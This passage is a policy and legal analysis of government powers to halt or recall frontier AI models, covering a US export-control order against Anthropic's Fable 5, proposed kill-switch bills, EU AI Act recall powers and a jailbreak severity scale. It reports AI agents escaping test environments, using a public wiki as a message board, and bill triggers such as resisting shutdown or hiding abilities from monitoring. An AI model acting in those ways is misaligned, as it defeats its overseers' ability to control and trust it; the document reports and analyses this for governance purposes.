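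Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could also treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology to include "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer could be controlled technology. This argument would avoid the difficulty over release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

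But Lutnick required a licence for the models, not for particular answers, and he did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential access. Most answers, such as advice on French tax law, would also fall outside the theory because they would not help with a cyberattack. To ban all foreign use on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The scope of the jailbreak therefore matters legally as well as politically. If it was as narrow as the evidence suggests, a total ban is difficult to defend.

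Rozenshtein thought the government's legal framework was at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it novel and uncertain. Neither found clear authority for cutting off ordinary foreign customers. The order still worked because Anthropic shut the models down within hours, much faster than a court could have decided whether the company had to.

### The missing rule and other routes

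The Biden administration tried to add model weights to the control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have given them a classification number, which developers could have used to check whether they needed a licence. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation". When the administration wanted to restrict Fable 5 a year later, it had no general rule to apply and used a confidential letter to one company instead.

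Keeping the Diffusion Rule would not have been enough, because a control on weights would not have reached Anthropic's customers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would address that gap. Rozenshtein explains that it would extend export jurisdiction to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. He reads the vote as a sign that the House thought current law did not go that far. That is a reasonable inference but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt. Since the act would apply only to controlled technology, Commerce would still need a list entry or a valid letter for the model. With the act and either of those, it would have much stronger legal authority to cut off the firm in Lyon.

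Sanctions law reaches further than export controls, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the Treasury restrict transactions as well as exports. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. However, an amendment to the act protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology is a poor substitute, because the government designed it to keep risky foreign products out of the country. Commerce cannot simply adopt the Treasury's broader reading, because its power comes from a different statute.

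### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech's suit of June 23, *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, could have tested these arguments. The Next Web reported that the company also said it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing the order.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it had built into its own platform. The claim mattered because Lutnick had addressed the order to Anthropic, and a customer has to show that the order harmed it too. Legion argued that the order exceeded both the export and emergency-powers statutes, and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

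It is unclear whether the court ever ruled. After the government withdrew the order, a judge had little left to cancel, and courts usually dismiss such cases. They can still hear one when the government could easily repeat what it did, and Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the controls back. Unless the court decided the case, the main legal question from June is still open, and Commerce could send another letter on the same theory.

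### Voluntary arrangements

The administration's formal policy on frontier models is voluntary. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The order does not let officials block a release if they dislike what they find. It is usually dated June 2, though *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates it June 1.

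Early access can still lead to a hold, because officials who find a flaw in those 30 days can ask the developer to wait. Since June, developers have known that Commerce may send a letter if they refuse. A request can also work without an order, as it did when OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop the model.

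### The bills compared

Members of Congress have proposed several powers to stop AI models, but none had become law by early December 2026. On July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, the same day. Senators are negotiating a third measure, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes based on Reuters reporting. They had published no text by mid-September.

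| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | The government; no agency named |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A judgment that a model is unsafe |
| Models covered | Systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those with the most advanced capabilities |
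| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Not reported |
| How an order ends | No rule | Expires after 45 or 90 days unless renewed; the Secretary must lift it earlier if its stated criteria are met | Not reported |
| Court review | Appeals court in Washington, within 60 days | District court in Washington, after a final order | Federal court |

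### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under Lieu and Moran's bill, a covered company that failed to keep the technical ability to stop its models, cut off users and suspend accounts could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability in proportion to the danger. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check.

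Four kinds of incident count. One is unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other three require no harm: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the last category could include minor failures, because AI agents sometimes do things nobody asked for. The requirement that the order be proportionate would have to prevent an excessive response.

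The incident must also have happened outside structured testing. Fable 5 had not escaped anyone's control or caused measurable damage, so the bill would probably not have allowed the June order. It might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face either, although the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

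The revenue threshold may create another gap. A company qualifies if it earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, a new release would have no earnings from the previous year, and the bill would not apply when officials know least about the model. There is no gap if the phrase covers the company's AI systems in general. The sponsors could clarify this now with a few words, or the department could do so later when it updates the definitions by rule.

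A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would then have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no test for lifting them, so a company that had fixed its model would still have to persuade the Secretary or a court to lift the order.

### The FRONTIER Act

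Obernolte and Trahan's bill is much closer to a full law on regulatory holds. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, including training, as well as its release or internal use, for everyone or only for certain users or purposes. The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary would have to consult but could overrule.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone build or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The minor vulnerabilities in Amazon's report would fall far below this threshold, so officials would have had to rely on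 their fear of a wider jailbreak.

The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This timing applies to the risk rather than the harm, so a model that could help someone build a weapon two years from now arguably presents a risk today.

The definition also complicates Anthropic's best argument from June, that weaker models could find the same flaws. The bill excludes information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so getting the same answer from GPT-5.5 would not trigger the exclusion. But elsewhere the bill counts help with weapons only if it "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a rival's public chatbot is publicly available. Congress should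 choose between these readings before a hold depends on them.

An order would begin as a provisional one. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too close. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Alder on March 1:

1. Alder has until March 11 to request a hearing, at which Commerce must show its evidence and prove that it is adequate.
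2. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses on April 15 at the latest. The Secretary may replace it with a final order before then, but must first make a written finding that gives facts and reasons.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for another 90 days, any number of times, but needs a new finding on current facts each time.

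Alder can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. Every order must include the criteria for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger, neither of which Anthropic had in June.

Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A hold as short as the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge looking at the evidence. A customer such as Legion would also have no right to the department's own hearing.

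The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like Lutnick's would be unenforceable if it rested on that ground. But Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. Commerce could argue that this is a separate concern and keep using export law, and so avoid the bill's hearing, deadlines and written finding. To replace letters like his, the bill would need to mention export controls by name.

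The July text may change, since Trahan released an outline of a revised version on November 19. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision would override only state laws that protect people less. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revision would reportedly add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Neither account mentions a change to the emergency orders, and no new bill text had appeared by late November.

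### The Senate draft and the calendar

The Senate talks involve John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat among the negotiators. Their draft would let the government block a model's release and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests, so it is unclear whether the draft would create an occasional emergency power or something close to a licensing system.

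Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed a much broader restriction, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The pause resembles a hold because it has an end point, but it would apply to a whole class of work, so a developer could not end it by making its own model safer.

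Any of these bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Lieu wants his passed before then. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the chances of some law in 2027. But AP found no clear agreement on what it should contain, and Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry.

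### State powers

California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws. It is unclear whether any of them lets a state official order a model's shutdown. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office has said federal law would take over the role of these state laws.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would override new state duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports. A state could not, for example, make a developer get an outside auditor's approval before release. But a state could argue that it may still pass a law letting a state official halt a dangerous model, because that power does not clearly fall within the three areas and the clause that makes the federal procedure exclusive binds only federal officials.

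The bill would give states a limited way to stop a model. Large developers could not develop, release or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with Commerce. A state attorney general who had signed up to receive the federal incident reports could ask a court for an injunction to enforce that rule. The developer could resolve the case by filing a current statement, however dangerous the model was.

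## How have the EU and other countries imposed and lifted holds?

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, a kind of power that Congress is still debating. The Commission had not used this power by early December. Several other countries have stopped AI services and later let them return, but they used privacy or content laws not written for frontier models.

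### How the Commission examines a model

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, which usually means the developer. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

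The Commission can begin by demanding documents under Article 91. If the documents don't settle whether the provider is obeying the law, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which sets out this power, also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access to the model.

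Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also allows testers to access the weights and the computers that host the model, and to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. They can be given every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the provider cannot study the tests and adjust the model to pass them.

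Under the regulation, each decision determines whether testers work on the provider's machines or receive their own copy of the weights. If they receive a copy, the Commission or its experts would also hold the weights. In September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Finding testers may also be hard. The Commission must consider any contracts an outside expert has had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models as very thin, and many of them presumably work with the developers.

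### The power to restrict, withdraw or recall

After an evaluation, or in some cases without one, the Commission can ask the provider to act. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure:

- The provider complies with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU.
- The provider reduces a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
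- The provider restricts the model's availability on the market, withdraws it or recalls it.

The only stated condition for the third measure, the hold, is that it be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this means the Commission needs an evaluation before it can demand a better filter, but not before it can demand a recall. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires official action to be proportionate. The first measure does not cover Article 55, which contains the special safety duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider neglected those duties, the Commission would have to use the second or third measure.

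The act defines "withdraw" and "recall" separately, although it does so for AI systems rather than for models. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers. A recall is also meant to get the product back from existing customers or disable it. The two have nearly the same effect when the developer runs the model as an online service, but they differ for a customer with its own copy, such as the cloud company that planned to run Heron in Dublin.

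Article 93 speaks of a "request", but a provider cannot safely ignore one. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore owe up to €1.2 billion. The same ceiling applies to a provider that refuses access for an evaluation or gives misleading information. (Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for those failures, but the official text has no such tier.)

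Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and wait for a reply. A defiant provider could keep selling the model in the meantime.

Article 93 also sets no expiry date for a restriction and no test for lifting it, so a provider that had fixed its model would have to persuade the Commission that the restriction was no longer necessary. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes both an expiry date and a test for lifting restrictions.

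### Commitments that close the case

Article 93 allows for a settlement. Before asking for a measure, the AI Office may open another structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law.

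The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings when a provider breaks its commitments. Suppose the AI Office tests Heron and finds that it helps users attack power grids. Alder offers to install a new filter and to limit the model's most advanced security functions to vetted customers. The Commission adopts a decision that binds Alder to both promises and closes the case. If Alder removes the filter a year later because customers complained, the Commission can reopen the case.

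This is conditional release written into law, because the provider keeps or regains access to the market by accepting duties, and the authority can act again if the provider breaches them. The Commission can also reopen a case if the measures do not work, if its decision was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. Lutnick reserved a similar right on June 30, but his covers any change in circumstances, while the European rule requires a significant change in the risk. A European provider would also have a formal decision recording its promises.

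Article 93 is an imperfect example of conditional release. The dialogue comes before the request for a measure, so providers would mostly make commitments to avoid a hold. Commitments would end a hold only if the Commission had already taken the model off the market, for example in an emergency.

If a provider broke its commitment, the hold would not return automatically. The Commission can reopen only proceedings that lead to a fine, so it would need a new measure to remove the model again. It is also unclear whether breaking a commitment is punishable in itself. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, and a provider could argue that it had volunteered the commitment. The Commission could avoid this argument by formally requesting the same safeguard and fining the provider if it refused.

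### The emergency route

The European power closest to the US order of June is in the implementing regulation rather than the AI Act's articles on enforcement. Before opening proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the act protects. It must also make a preliminary finding, based on the evidence, that the provider has infringed the act.

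Having to show an infringement could matter a great deal. If a customer discovered a serious jailbreak that a careful developer had missed, the model might be dangerous even though the developer had broken no rule. The Commission would have to argue that the developer had failed in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Because that duty is broad, the Commission could often make this argument, but it would be weak against a company that had tested thoroughly.

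A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to issue interim orders. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. Neither provision mentions interim orders. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request a withdrawal, so an interim order only lets it use an existing power sooner. But an order goes further than a request, and no court has ruled on the question because the Commission has not issued an interim order.

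### Rights of defence and appeal

Article 94 of the act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers procedural rights that Anthropic did not have in June. The rights come from an older EU law on product safety, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). An authority must state the exact grounds for any measure and tell the company what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to be heard before the authority acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

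If the Commission wants to impose a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It also gets the documents those findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file under confidentiality terms, but only after the Commission has sent its findings. A provider contesting an urgent withdrawal may therefore have to argue its case before it has seen most of the evidence.

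The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Article 101 gives the court this power only over fines. To overturn a restriction or withdrawal, the provider would have to ask the EU's courts to annul the decision under the ordinary procedure in the EU treaties, and would generally have two months to file. Filing does not suspend the decision, but the provider can ask a judge to suspend it until the court rules.

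### What the Commission has used since August

Companies had to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the Commission prefers to start with these talks and use its formal powers only when the talks are not enough. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office took on 38 more people as enforcement began. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

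The AI Office first used its formal powers in late August, when it sent requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24, which is probably more accurate because his firm represents model providers in the EU. One set of requests concerned safety, external testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

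The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that Brussels could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before. On September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, though nobody has described those tests as an Article 92 evaluation.

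The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had sent both companies specific questions on November 6, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questioning to October, so the Commission may have sent more than one set of questions. Providers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said they had. But the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

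*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to use its full powers, up to removing models from the market.

In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only requests for information, which are the first and mildest of the Commission's powers. The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92, any measure under Article 93 or any binding commitments.

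A market hold is also poorly suited to these incidents, which happened during testing. The act exempts some research, though Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not contain a copy that escapes from a laboratory in California. Binding commitments on test security would address the problem more directly.

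### Holds that other countries lifted

In practice, holds have come from national authorities. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. Citing the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, it objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy.

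In April the Garante published a list of changes OpenAI had to make, most of them by April 30. ChatGPT returned on April 28 with a fuller privacy notice, a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training, and a question about the user's age. The Garante let the service return before OpenAI had built a proper age-verification system, which had a later deadline. It kept investigating, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI contested the fine in court.

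On July 2, 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy that let the company train AI on Brazilians' posts, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day. The ANPD doubted that Meta had a valid legal basis and was concerned about children's data. Meta then switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil, which the order had not required. The ANPD lifted the suspension on August 30, after Meta submitted a plan to notify users, make opting out simpler and exclude the data of under-18s for the time being.

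South Korea's hold on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was the narrowest. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended a pause, and DeepSeek removed its app from Korean app stores on February 15, 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies abroad without proper consent. The app returned on April 28, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

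In January 2026, three governments in Southeast Asia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia acted on January 10, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines around the middle of the month. All three restored access within weeks, after the company made promises or changes. Indonesia expressly made the release conditional and said it could block Grok again. Grok stayed available in Europe. Help Net Security reports that the European Commission responded to the same problem by opening a formal investigation of X, the platform that hosts Grok, under the Digital Services Act.

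| Hold | Legal ground | What stopped | Approximate length | Terms of return | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy law | The service in Italy | 4 weeks | Privacy notice, right to object, age question | Fine of €15 million, which OpenAI contested |
| Brazil, Meta, 2024 | Privacy law | Training on Brazilians' data | 8 weeks | Notices, easier opt-out, no data from minors for now | The ANPD continued its oversight |
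| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Privacy law | New app downloads | 10 weeks | New privacy policy, changes to data transfers | The commission said it would check compliance |
| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Online content rules | Access to Grok | 3 weeks | Written promises to prevent misuse | The government kept the option of a new block |
| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Online content rules | Access to Grok | 2 weeks | Added safety measures | The regulator said it would monitor Grok |
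| Philippines, Grok, 2026 | Online content and child-protection rules | Access to Grok | 1 week | A promise to remove the harmful image functions | The authorities said they would monitor Grok |

None of these holds cut off all access to a company's models. While ChatGPT was closed in Italy, Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, and some reached ChatGPT itself by disguising their location. Meta published new open-weight Llama models three weeks into the Brazilian hold. Throughout the Korean hold, anyone, including people in Seoul, could download the weights of DeepSeek's main model. This access hardly mattered to the authorities, who wanted the companies to treat people's data differently or stop producing certain images. It would matter much more if a hold were meant to protect people from a model's dangerous capabilities.

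The cases are better evidence about bargaining. Each authority could close or limit something the company wanted to offer in its country, and asked for changes the company could make in weeks. OpenAI in particular knew what it had to do because the Garante had published its terms. OpenAI and Meta also shut down more than their orders required, as Anthropic later did.

But some holds have failed. In January 2025 the Garante also acted against DeepSeek, which had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. An offer to lift a hold gives a company little reason to comply if it denies being in the market.

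Most of the authorities accepted plans or promises and said they would check compliance, but the public record contains little about what they found. Italy's fine was largely for conduct before ChatGPT's return, so it does not show that OpenAI broke the terms of its release.

The Garante and the ANPD kept one advantage by lifting their holds without closing their cases, because they could go on gathering evidence while users had the service back. When the Commission makes commitments binding under Article 93, it also declares that there are no further grounds for action, so it would have to justify reopening the case if it later had doubts. It could keep more leverage by accepting a fix informally, letting the model return, and offering to close the case only after the fix had worked for some months.

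## When should a hold begin, and when must it end?

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a law that would let the government stop dangerous models. He compares the most capable models to aeroplanes and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if their makers get them wrong. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a release. Lutnick's order had much the same effect as using that power, but it followed almost none of the procedure Amodei described. So some people who want the government to have such a power still objected to how it acted in June.

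### The case for a standing power

Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only over those risks. Anthropic had previously asked mostly for transparency laws because, Amodei explains, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and an early law could have burdened developers and still missed the real risks. He now considers the danger proven, mainly by what Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity.

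The case for a hold power does not depend on trusting Anthropic. Transformer argued that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. A developer earns the revenue from a release, while other people suffer most of the damage if it goes wrong, so even an honest developer will tend to accept too much risk. Outside testing does not fix this if the developer can ignore the results. Khan points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Amodei's essay, could not block a deployment.

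Anthropic's detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), is more cautious than the essay. It offers lawmakers a version in which the agency may not act on its own opinion of the risk. The agency could act only if reports were missing, an evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result, an evaluator had too little time or access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe with the safeguards switched on. It might also have to sue for a remedy.

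Amazon's report would probably not have met this test. As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon could not have acted as the independent evaluator, and the few vulnerabilities it found were far short of a catastrophe. The limits protect developers from holds based on an official's hunch, but they would also slow the agency down if an outsider found a dangerous jailbreak the day after release. Anthropic suggests handling that case with provisional measures that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

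### Objections and replies

Critics of the June order most feared that officials would use such a power against companies they disliked. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the Commerce Department had published no criteria and had singled out a company already fighting the administration in court, while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Any future administration could do the same to any developer it found inconvenient. Transformer made similar complaints and concluded that Congress should write a proper law.

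A law would only partly answer the objection. Officials would still choose which reports to pursue, and they might contact a friendly company informally but send an unfriendly one a formal letter. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standard. To make that enforceable, the law could require the authority to run the same test on comparable models before extending a hold. This is manageable, since Anthropic tested at least eight models within the 18 days of the June order.

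Security professionals worried instead that a hold deprives defenders of useful tools. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, reports that the Firefox team used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in a single release. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says that Anthropic showed the Amazon research to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity.

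Krikorian's own figures suggest that a short hold harms defenders less than it seems. By late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but only 97 had patches. That left defenders with about 1,500 known flaws and too few people to fix them. However, a model can also help write and check patches, so a hold slows that work too. The best solution is to let known defenders keep using the model during the hold, as the Commerce Department eventually did with Mythos 5.

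Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made a similar criticism, arguing that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that the plan would suppress open-source models. The framework partly avoids this problem because it applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds would exempt a start-up but not a large company that publishes its weights. Such a company would have the most to fear from a failed test because it cannot fix a model after people have downloaded it.

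Foreign customers may also stop relying on American models. After the June order, a French presidential candidate quoted by Just Security warned that a nation dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls on satellites, encryption and other technology pushed buyers towards foreign alternatives. Published rules and short deadlines would reduce this risk, since customers can plan for a two-week hold. But they can't remove it, because a French hospital using an American model would still depend on the US government's decision.

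### What evidence could justify a hold?

A jailbreak alone is not enough to justify a hold, because testers can find one in almost any model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The model stayed available after that finding.

The authority needs to know what an attacker gains from the bypass. To find out, someone other than its finder has to reproduce it, try variations, and then give the same tasks to other models and ordinary security tools. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for this testing. The government has not published any comparison of Fable 5 with other models.

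A process also needs a way to receive reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for disclosing security flaws. Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5, however, lets anyone submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and publish it once the timing is agreed. Without such channels, officials will tend to hear about jailbreaks from large companies with good government contacts, and those companies often have a commercial interest in the model.

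Even good tests will not produce a permanent threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report, explains that defenders keep patching old flaws while new ones appear, so an ability that is advanced today may be routine later. A law that listed forbidden abilities would soon be out of date, so it would be better to measure each finding against what attackers can already do.

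### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

Anthropic has proposed a scale that works this way. It outlined four criteria on June 30, and after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

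- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other widely available models.
- *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A published technique gets the full score, and one that only a trusted reporter knows gets zero.

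The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it before anyone else would have been dangerous. Today every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would rate CJS-0.

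In November 2026 Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft, and no other developer or government body appears to have adopted it. The scale covers only cybersecurity and does not link any level to a government hold. The stopping rule also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, because on Anthropic's evidence Amazon's finding would have involved little or no capability gain.

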